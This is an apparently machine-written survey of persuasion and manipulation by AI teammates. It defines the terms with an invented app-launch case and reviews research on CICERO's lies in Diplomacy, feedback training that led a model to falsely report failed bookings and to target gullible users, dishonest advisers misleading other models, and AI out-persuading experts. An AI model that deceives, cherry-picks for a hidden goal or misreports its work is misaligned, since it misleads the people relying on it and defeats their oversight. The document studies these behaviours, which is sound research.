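# Persuasion and manipulation by AI teammates

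## AI systems as teammates, and what counts as manipulation

A large language model is a computer system, trained on large amounts of text, that replies in writing to what people write. Companies now use these systems in group work, where they read documents, draft analyses, recommend courses of action and answer objections to them. This changes what their human colleagues believe and decide. Much of that influence is welcome, since an adviser who never changed anyone's mind would be useless. The worry is influence that bypasses people's judgement, which philosophers and, more recently, AI developers call manipulation.

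An invented case helps distinguish the terms. Five people who make a payments app must decide on Thursday whether to launch it on Monday. Their sixth teammate is an AI system. It has read the test logs, support messages and market research, which none of the five has read in full, and it argues for launching.

Suppose an AI teammate reports that 0.2% of an app's test payments failed, that the team had set its limit at 0.5%, and that nobody has yet tried the app on older phones, and it links to the log. This is rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and reasons that the others can inspect and reject. If it instead reports that the tests on older phones went well, knowing that nobody ran any, that is deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. It could also say nothing false but write privately to the designer, who held up the previous release, that people will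 remember who delayed this one as well. The message plays on her embarrassment and contains no information about the app. This is manipulation, which persuades by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and which includes deception.

Manipulation differs from coercion and overlaps with nudging. Coercion takes away people's options but leaves their reasoning alone. An AI that controlled the team's accounts would be using coercion if it threatened to lock them until the team approved the launch. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, as when the AI prepares the decision form with "launch on Monday" already ticked. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that whether a nudge manipulates depends on whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. By that test, a ticked box that nobody notices looks manipulative,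 but a reminder of the team's own launch checklist looks fine.

Writers differ over what "persuasion" means. Susser and colleagues limit it to giving reasons, as does Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it more broadly, to include manipulation. The broad sense, used below, suits experiments better because they usually measure how much people were influenced and cannot show how.

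### From tool to teammate

A spreadsheet that computes a failure rate is a tool, because a person chooses the question and judges the answer. An AI teammate contributes to a group's shared task in conversation with its human members, who weigh its contributions when they decide. The same model can serve as either at different times. *Machines as teammates* (Seeber, Bittner and colleagues, 2020) describes machines that draw inferences, test assumptions, debate propositions with evidence and arguments, propose solutions to unstructured problems and take part in decisions. This description makes arguing, and therefore persuading, part of a teammate's job.

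An AI's role as a teammate can affect how people hear its arguments. Members of a team normally assume that the others want the project to succeed, and they don't question whom each remark serves, as they would with a salesman. (How far people extend that assumption to an AI is an open question, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge.) El-Sayed and colleagues, who take trust to be a "willingness to depend" on another party despite the risk, also point out that long interactions allow a system to persuade in steps too small to notice and to adjust its approach to each reply. An AI teammate may also supply the evidence people use to check its advice. If the designer doubts the recommendation to launch, she will probably check it against the AI's own summary of the test logs.

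Social capability is a teammate's skill at modelling what others believe and want, negotiating, building rapport and adapting its language to them. The same skills make a teammate both more helpful and more influential. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) gives a small example. It used chat records from 145 people in 29 teams of five, who had to solve a fictional art theft by pooling clues that the experimenters had scattered among them. Westby and Riedl built a software agent for each person. The agent kept a probability distribution over the five possible answers for its own person and another for each teammate it could observe, and updated them all from the chat. For each teammate, it then chose the message it had seen that would bring that teammate's distribution closest to its own. In simulation, where no person received the messages, this raised the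 agents' accuracy from 77.2% to 82.1%, compared with 79.0% when they passed on messages at random.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p) = Σ q(i) ln[q(i)/p(i)], where q is the agent's belief and p the teammate's. The formula does not require q to be an honest belief. If q puts all its weight on one answer, such as "launch", the sum reduces to −ln p(launch). The agent would then pick, for each teammate, the available message that most raised that teammate's confidence in launching. Westby and Riedl did not build such an agent, but changing the target would be enough to turn theirs into one.

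The subject grew out of two largely separate lines of research, one on machines that write persuasive text and the other on collaboration. In the first, Duerr and Gloor's *Persuasive Natural Language Generation* (2021) reviewed 77 articles and grouped what makes a message persuasive under benevolence, linguistic appropriacy, logical argumentation and trustworthiness, with a further category for tools and datasets. The review was concerned with making messages effective, and its categories do not follow the later distinction between persuasion and manipulation. It places appeals to scarcity and to what everyone else is doing under benevolence, for example, while El-Sayed and colleagues list pressure to conform among manipulative strategies. In the second, Seeber and colleagues gathered 819 research questions from 65 researchers in 2018, when machine teammates were still hypothetical, and drew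 from them 17 "dualities", effects of such teammates that could turn out well or badly. According to *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026), theory is still behind the technology because most research before generative AI studied people's responses to behaviour that designers had fixed in advance.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

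El-Sayed and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, wrote the definition of manipulation on which the company bases its tests. It has three conditions. The system's output must be likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change a behaviour, belief or preference. It must do so "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics [mental shortcuts] or misrepresenting information". And it must do so in ways likely to "subvert or degrade the cognitive autonomy, quality, and/or integrity" of the person's decision-making. Rationally persuasive output is just as likely to convince people, but it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. According to a footnote that may be relevant to technical teams, even sound arguments do not count as rational persuasion if the listener cannot follow their terminology.

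The definition concerns how an output works, whether or not anything bad comes of it. Process harm, the damage to a person's ability to decide for herself, is therefore distinct from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the decision. Either can occur without the other. If embarrassment pushes the designer into approving a launch that goes well, she has still suffered process harm. Honest argument may lead the team to a launch that loses customers' money through a fault no test had revealed. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good reasons persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal, but that person cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

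*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind study that applies the definition, uses separate proxies for process harm and outcome harm. Manipulative propensity, the proxy for process harm, is how often a model's responses contain manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Persuasive efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how much people's beliefs or actions change after the interaction, compared with a control group. (Participants gave their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100; a percentage point, or pp, is one unit on such a scale or one per cent of a stated total.) Both proxies are imperfect. A changed belief is not in itself a harm, and efficacy includes changes produced by good arguments. Propensity cannot replace efficacy either, because how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict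 whether they succeeded.

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does process harm, but not everyone agrees on what that harm is. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, denies that manipulation amounts to a loss of autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss has to show it empirically. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds a welfare objection to the one from autonomy. Manipulators substitute their own choice for that of the people who must live with the result and who probably know more about it. That argument is weaker than usual in the launch case, where the AI has read everything and the humans have not, although they presumably still know best what they want from the product.

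### True facts, chosen for a hidden purpose

Suppose the firm supplying the AI earns a fee on every payment and, without telling the team, has instructed the AI to favour early launches. The AI then has a covert goal, meaning an outcome it has been told or trained to pursue and does not disclose. It has read nine findings that bear on the decision, six in favour of launching and three against. It reports only the six in favour, and does so accurately, without inventing anything or flattering anyone.

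Presenting only six of the nine findings is probably manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, though the fit is loose. The six findings are likely to convince the team, which will make a worse decision than if it had seen all nine. The misrepresentation condition is harder to meet, because no single sentence misrepresents anything. It is met only if the six findings together misrepresent the state of the evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features through which models persuade, which suggests that they would accept this reading. But six true and relevant facts also come close to meeting their definition of rational persuasion, which they concede is hard to separate from manipulation in practice.

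Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what exactly has to stay hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. In the launch case, the team knows that the AI's goal is a launch but does not know the reason for the selection. Whether this counts as manipulation therefore depends on which of these must be hidden, which the short definition does not specify.

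Requiring manipulation to be hidden raises another problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes. People commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that these are attempts at hidden influence that failed to stay hidden. The encyclopedia also describes a revision by the philosopher Radim Belohrad, which requires the intent to be covert but not the influence. That would cover the launch case well. Current work on language models tends to treat covertness as typical of manipulation but not necessary, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does, and that seems safer.

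The philosopher Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, defines manipulation in *Manipulation* (2025) as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. Akbulut and colleagues borrow his phrase "faulty mental state". Of the three accounts, Noggle's fits the launch case best, because the team wrongly takes the six findings, each of them true, for a fair summary of what the AI has read. The account also explains how disclosure can help. If the AI had begun by saying that its supplier profits from a launch and that it would present only the case in favour, the others could have listened as they would to a lawyer and looked for the rest of the evidence themselves. The same six sentences would then have misled nobody. Readers therefore often cannot tell from a transcript alone whether a teammate manipulated anyone, because they also need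 to know what it left out and what its colleagues thought it was doing.

Every summary has to leave something out, but that does not excuse an AI for choosing what to leave out according to an aim that the reader would want to know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with a comparison. Passengers in a packed subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for the same job out of the door.

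Akbulut and colleagues ran an experimental condition close to this one, in which the model had a covert goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. Their control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures what conversation with the model adds to one-sided information, but not the effect of the one-sidedness itself.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

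Accounts of manipulation between people usually require intent. Susser and colleagues include "intentionally" in their definition. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's manipulator as an agent who intentionally influences another's attitudes. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) requires an intention to change a decision, an incentive to change it and some deniability. Read strictly, these accounts imply that a language model can manipulate only if it has intentions, and there is no settled way to find out whether it does. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this question by considering what an output is likely to do. Akbulut and colleagues build on their work but describe manipulation as "deliberately" subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, which again raises the question of whether the model has intentions.

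A definition that leaves out intent altogether may treat honest mistakes as manipulation. Suppose the AI misreads a log and reports that the app passed its tests on older phones. The report convinces people, misrepresents the facts and leads to a worse decision, so it may well count as manipulative under the wording of the 2024 definition, though most people would call it an error. Klenk makes a related complaint that an earlier, very broad definition counts too many things as manipulation and leaves designers with more requirements than they can meet.

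"Deliberately" could mean several things for a language model. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI systems, considers equating a model's intent with its design features or its instructions. It allows that intent might also be implicit in a goal that the model can reach only by deceiving, or emerge in ways that no designer or user foresaw. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test for models), uses a more observable criterion, comparing what a model writes in a separate "thought" section with what it then tells the user. It counts a fabrication when the answer states specific figures for which the thought contains no solid evidence. This method is practical, but it assumes that the written thought reflects what produced the answer, which may not be true.

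Another proxy for intent would be to reverse the model's goal, keep the facts the same, and check whether its errors and omissions reverse too. Honest mistakes should not consistently favor one side, so if a model reports six of nine findings and all six favor the supplier, its omissions are probably not honest mistakes. On this reading, a model misleads deliberately when its statements follow a goal at the expense of the evidence, a definition that requires no claim about its inner life.

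### Reliance, automation bias and calibration

For the five people deciding on Thursday, whether they follow bad advice matters more than the intent behind it. Reliance means acting on the AI's advice, and it is appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, even when other evidence points to a different answer. Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches its reliability. A team's trust can match the AI's reliability on average and still lead to poor decisions about when to follow it. If the AI is right on 80% of questions, and the team follows it on 80% without being able to tell which answers are right, the team responds correctly only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if it always followed the AI.

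People can trust an AI teammate too little or too much. Seeber and colleagues cite expert polygraph examiners whose accuracy did not improve when they worked with an AI, because its challenges threatened their confidence in their own skill and they disregarded its correct recommendations. They also cite children who went along with a small humanoid robot's opinion against their own judgement. Both findings predate today's language models, and neither comes from a standing team, so they illustrate both errors but provide little evidence of how common either would be among colleagues.

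A covert goal makes it harder for people to calibrate their trust in an AI, because they base that trust on its track record. If an AI helps accurately with forty routine questions, it deserves the team's trust on those questions, but the team will also trust it on the one question where its goal differs from theirs.

### Where a covert goal comes from

The operator, the company that sets the system up, may write the goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions that users do not normally see. Akbulut and colleagues did this in their experiments. An outsider may also get control of the system, in which case the operator is a victim along with the team. *I'm Sorry Dave* compares such a system to a human insider whom a hostile state directs or coerces.

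Training can produce the same tendency without anyone asking for it. Developers commonly adjust models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's responses and training makes the kinds they prefer more frequent. Klenk observes that rewarding effective influence creates a strong incentive to slide from rational persuasion into manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues report that RLHF can lead models to project false confidence and give positive feedback, and so encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The research they summarise dates from 2022 and 2023 and covers models that developers have since replaced, so it is evidence that RLHF can have this effect, but not of how often it does so now. In the launch case, a sycophantic AI might notice that the product manager badly wants to go ahead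 on Monday and report the same six findings it would have reported under the supplier's instruction.

The team couldn't tell at the time whether the AI was following an operator's instruction, an outsider's instruction or a habit from training, but an investigator might be able to later. An auditor can ask to read the operator's instruction. An outsider's instruction may have been in a document that the AI opened once. A habit from training has no written instruction to find, and would show only as a bias in one direction over many decisions.

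## Tests of models' social and strategic abilities

Researchers often test models' social capability in games, because the rules define success and a computer can record every promise and every move.

### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

The best-known example is CICERO, a system Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. One player's army can support another's, so everyone needs allies, but promises aren't binding.

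Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how CICERO joined a planning program to a language model. The planner first predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far, using a model that had learned from records of human games. It then adjusted the predictions for self-interest. It assumed that each player would choose a policy π, meaning a probability for every possible set of orders, so as to maximise

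U(π) = u(π) − λ·D(π‖τ).

Here u is the player's expected result, τ is the policy that people usually follow after such a conversation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Westby and Riedl's agent also used. The larger λ is, the more closely the planner's predictions follow people's usual behavior rather than whatever would get them the best result. CICERO could therefore take a promise into account without relying on it when the other player would gain by breaking it.

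The planner next chose an "intent", a move for CICERO and a move for the player it was writing to. CICERO's move was the one it planned to make at that moment, and the other player's was whichever of his reasonably likely moves was best for CICERO. The language model turned the intent into a message, such as a request for support. Filters then removed messages that made no sense or contradicted the intent. Another filter removed messages that would worsen CICERO's expected result, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. So although Meta designed CICERO to be honest, the system left out information when that served its own interest, much like the AI that reports six findings out of nine.

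Meta entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, without telling the other players it was an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their method had kept CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, promised England support there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another, after a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

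Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said that CICERO never intentionally betrays an ally but sometimes changes its mind. *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how that could be technically true. CICERO recalculated its intents every time it sent or received a message, so each message, including the promise to England, may have matched its plan at that moment. The post rejects this defence, arguing that what matters is whether the messages and moves together misled someone and cost him the game. That seems right for anyone who has to rely on such a system. If a message only has to match the plan when it is sent, an AI teammate could say that it will test the app on older phones, drop the plan a minute later without telling anyone, and still count as honest. A change of mind also cannot explain the story about the girlfriend, which did not concern a plan.

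CICERO's success also does not show that it was good at persuading people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between CICERO and people who knew that a bot was playing. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the orders they intended to give. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if the final orders included a move that someone had suggested and that the initial orders had not contained. By this measure, people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO in only 10.9%. It still won 20 of the 24 games. (Copies of CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance.)

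In each of a further 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards winning), with a margin of error that included zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, concludes in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO plays well because it was trained on a lot of Diplomacy and can choose good moves.

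Distrust may explain part of CICERO's low success rate. Most players could identify it by the end of a game, and they marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet an automated check found that CICERO broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke commitments to one another in 1.5% of theirs. Only about half of the broken commitments the check reported were real. But the players were poor judges too. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, the senders had labelled only five as lies. The players' suspicion seems to have depended more on who sent a message than on whether it was true.

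### General-purpose models

CICERO's language model was small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it could do little except talk about Diplomacy. More recent tests use general-purpose models, which have no planner built for a particular game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduces software for testing any language model on the full game, including negotiation. Its review of earlier work includes GameBench, a 2024 test made up of several strategy games, in which no model matched human players and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play.

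Models have done better in social deduction games, where some players have a secret role and the others try to expose them through discussion. Park and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 "killed" other players and convinced the survivors that it was innocent. A more recent test uses Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors sabotage a spaceship's crew. *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs* reports that, in this test, models trained by reinforcement learning were very good at producing deception but worse at detecting it. If the same imbalance exists at work, a team could not count on one AI to notice when another was being deceptive.

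Theory-of-mind tests measure whether a model can work out what others believe and want. Harder questions involve one person's beliefs about another's, such as what the designer thinks the product manager believes. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Street and colleagues, which reports that language models have reached adult human performance on such tasks. The questions usually come with a short story that contains everything needed to answer them. An AI teammate would have to infer its colleagues' beliefs from scattered messages, and nobody would check whether it was right.

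There is some evidence that newer models are more influential. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models available by July 2025. It placed most of them in a "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation, meaning that they need stronger safeguards but do not need to be suspended. It also found that safety scores in this area were gradually declining in newer models. The lab counts any significant shift in the opinion of a person or another model as successful persuasion or manipulation, so a lower safety score probably means that a model has more influence, whether its arguments are good or bad.

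Models' social abilities are probably improving, but it is unclear by how much because the studies measured different things. GameBench measured how well models played, the theory-of-mind tasks measured what they understood, and Shanghai AI Lab measured how far opinions moved. Establishing a trend in negotiation would require testing successive models on the same negotiation and comparing them with the same human baseline. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures in GameBench are poor evidence about current models.

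### How training for approval can produce manipulation

A model may be able to manipulate people and still have no tendency to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrate one way in which training can create the tendency. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and put it through a repeated cycle:

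1. The model talked to simulated users, whose parts other language models played.
2. The simulated users rated its replies, as people do when they click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. A training algorithm made the kinds of reply with the best ratings more likely and the kinds with the worst ratings less likely.
4. The altered model went back to the first step.

This cycle can occur without a plan to deceive. A model's replies vary at random, so a few will be slightly more flattering or less candid than the rest. If users rate those replies higher, the next version of the model will produce more of them, and some will be even more flattering or less candid.

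Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four situations the researchers set up. In one, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often claimed the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or it carried on as if it had not yet tried to book. In the other three situations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreed with extreme political opinions. The booking case is the closest to teamwork, because colleagues often cannot see the work an AI teammate does and judge it by the AI's own report.

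Every simulated user in these first experiments rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for users seeking something like a therapist's advice. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them in harmful plans and to give everyone else proper advice.

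An example with invented scores shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose users give +1 to the kind of reply they reward and −1 to the other kind. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 per user, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the reply it rewards averages 1. This is only 0.04 more than the model that gives everyone sound advice, but it is the highest possible score, and training pushes towards it. Telling the groups apart depends on reading people, so greater social capability could make this targeting easier to learn. A team that never trained the AI could still be affected, because the developer's other users could already have taught the model to behave this way.

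Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, and both were only partly effective. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour did not fall much, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But the model did score better on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking case, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had been made, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

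Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not detect the change either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. This makes sense, because a model that misbehaves only with a few recognisable people will seem harmless to a tester who does not resemble them.

The researchers also asked the model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no written reasoning. This is a problem for *CogManip*'s comparison of thoughts with answers, because training may distort both in the same direction and leave no difference to find.

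All of these users were simulated, and the researchers concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback, which is plausible. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters about whether the models' answers were correct. However, paid raters should be harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it.

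The same behaviour emerged when Williams and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model. But these models are all from 2024, and developers now train much larger ones with different methods. The study is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not show how often this happens in products people use today.

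### Language models persuading other language models

An AI teammate's arguments may reach a person through another AI. For example, the product manager in the launch case might ask a personal assistant model to read all the advice and recommend a decision. Ko and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement by giving a deciding model a question with a known answer, along with the answers and reasons of five other models. They had secretly instructed some of the five to argue for a wrong answer.

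Most of the deciding models withstood one or two dishonest advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. When all five advisers were dishonest, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Ko and colleagues compare this to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong.

Some of this conformity is reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each model, including the one deciding, is independently right 70% of the time. If the deciding model and one adviser favour A and the other four advisers choose B, the odds are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of B, so the deciding model should change its answer. Its error is to treat the advisers as honest and independent, as people normally treat their colleagues.

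Being swayed by an adviser's style is harder to justify. When a single dishonest adviser wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell by about 10 percentage points on questions whose text contained enough information to answer them. When three dishonest advisers appealed to credibility, logic or emotion instead of arguing neutrally, the model's accuracy fell by up to 7 percentage points on questions whose text did not settle the answer. These appeals did not further reduce the accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

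More capable advisers were also more persuasive. GPT-4o misled the deciding models more effectively than GPT-4o mini did. Ko and colleagues suggest that better social reasoning may make a model both more persuasive and more susceptible to sophisticated persuasion. However, the evidence on susceptibility comes mainly from two sizes of one model.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, found that a single dishonest participant in a debate between models lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. A lone adviser did less harm in most of Ko and colleagues' tests, possibly because the advisers there gave their opinions once and could not respond to one another. In a debate, a dishonest participant can answer objections and win over others, who then repeat its case.

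Adding models or rounds of debate did not reliably help, nor did simple warnings in the models' instructions. Kraidia and colleagues also let models look up documents before arguing, and had them draft several answers and keep the best. Both techniques normally improve a model's answers, but here they sometimes made the misleading arguments more credible, even when the documents were poor. A team therefore can't assume that an argument is sound because an AI has attached references to it.

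These percentages do not transfer directly to people. The deciding models in Ko and colleagues' experiments answered once, from the text they were given, and had no memory of who had misled them before. The designer in the launch case could open the test log, ask an engineer, or remember that the AI was wrong last month. But she might also be tired, rushed or reluctant to delay another release, which would not affect a language model in the same way. Some of the influence may also be specific to models. In several tasks, advisers running Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen-based deciding models more than advisers running GPT-4o did, perhaps because models from the same family write and reason alike. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study groups that include people.

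### Abilities in games and behaviour at work

One system that Park and colleagues discuss is Pluribus, a poker program that successfully bluffed people into folding. Bluffing is part of playing poker well and is not evidence that a program or a person is dishonest at work. Diplomacy players likewise expect betrayal, unlike colleagues planning a product launch. A model's score in such a game shows what it can do when deception is allowed and rewarded, but gives little indication of how often it would deceive people who had not agreed to play. The experiments on groups of models have a similar limitation. The researchers designed or instructed the dishonest participants to mislead, so the results cannot show how often a model would do this unasked.

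A model can play a strategy game well without having much influence on the other players. CICERO beat most of its human opponents at Diplomacy, but its attempts to change their plans succeeded only about half as often as the humans' attempts to change one another's plans.

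## Experiments on how strongly AI conversation persuades

CICERO rarely changed the other players' plans, but newer models are much better at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several of them with debating champions and professional canvassers, and the models were more persuasive. The researchers, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. They preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting data.

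### AI against expert persuaders

In the first experiment, paid online participants rated how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The partner was either a person or a language model, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. This active control allows researchers to subtract any change that comes from chatting with an AI or from answering the same question twice.

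The models raised people's agreement by about 13 percentage points. The table shows the results for four groups of human persuaders, including canvassers from the third experiment.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
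| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive, by 4.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 3.1 to 6.1. However, the human persuaders were held back by a rule against pasting text or typing while waiting for a reply. The rule kept AI-written text out of their conversations, but it also stopped them from using prepared material, which they could use at work.

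An average can hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best individual, a debater, was still 4.0 pp below the AI. (The method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, because a handful of conversations is weak evidence about one person. Without that adjustment, a few people came out significantly ahead of the AI, but fewer than chance alone would produce.)

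Participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey, so the fourth experiment used real money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children took part, along with a model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also donated more. However, the stake was small, and participants had only just earned the money. The canvassers were also typing, though most of their experience was presumably in speech.

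### Why the AI won

Forty-three of the debaters came back for the second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims that someone could check. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 pp. (That figure uses only the AI's conversations in the second experiment. The same kind of comparison puts its lead before coaching at 6.0 pp, because the AI did better in the first experiment than on average across the three.)

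In the first experiment, the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each message and wrote messages about as long as a debater's.

Shortening the messages took some work, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers reset the limit each day so that the average over the whole experiment would match the debaters'. If E is the debaters' average, p the share of conversations already collected and M the model's average so far, the next limit was

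ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p).

For example, if E was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, its limit for the second half would start at (51 − 30)/0.5 = 42 words.

The limits removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on both argument strength and how much they learned from it. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only about half as much, and participants found the limited AI more human.

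The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness more generally, accounting for 89% of the variation in average effects across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

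It is unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular reader. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Judging by length would be a mental shortcut of the kind El-Sayed and colleagues include in their definition of manipulation. The other two explanations are compatible with rational persuasion as long as the claims are true.

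The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, however. The limits changed both the AI's speed and the length of its messages, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 claims, which brought them to between four and five per conversation. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have been more persuasive per claim than the AI, which compensated by making more claims.

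### What makes one model more persuasive than another

Several of the same researchers had already identified information as important in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 percentage points more when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

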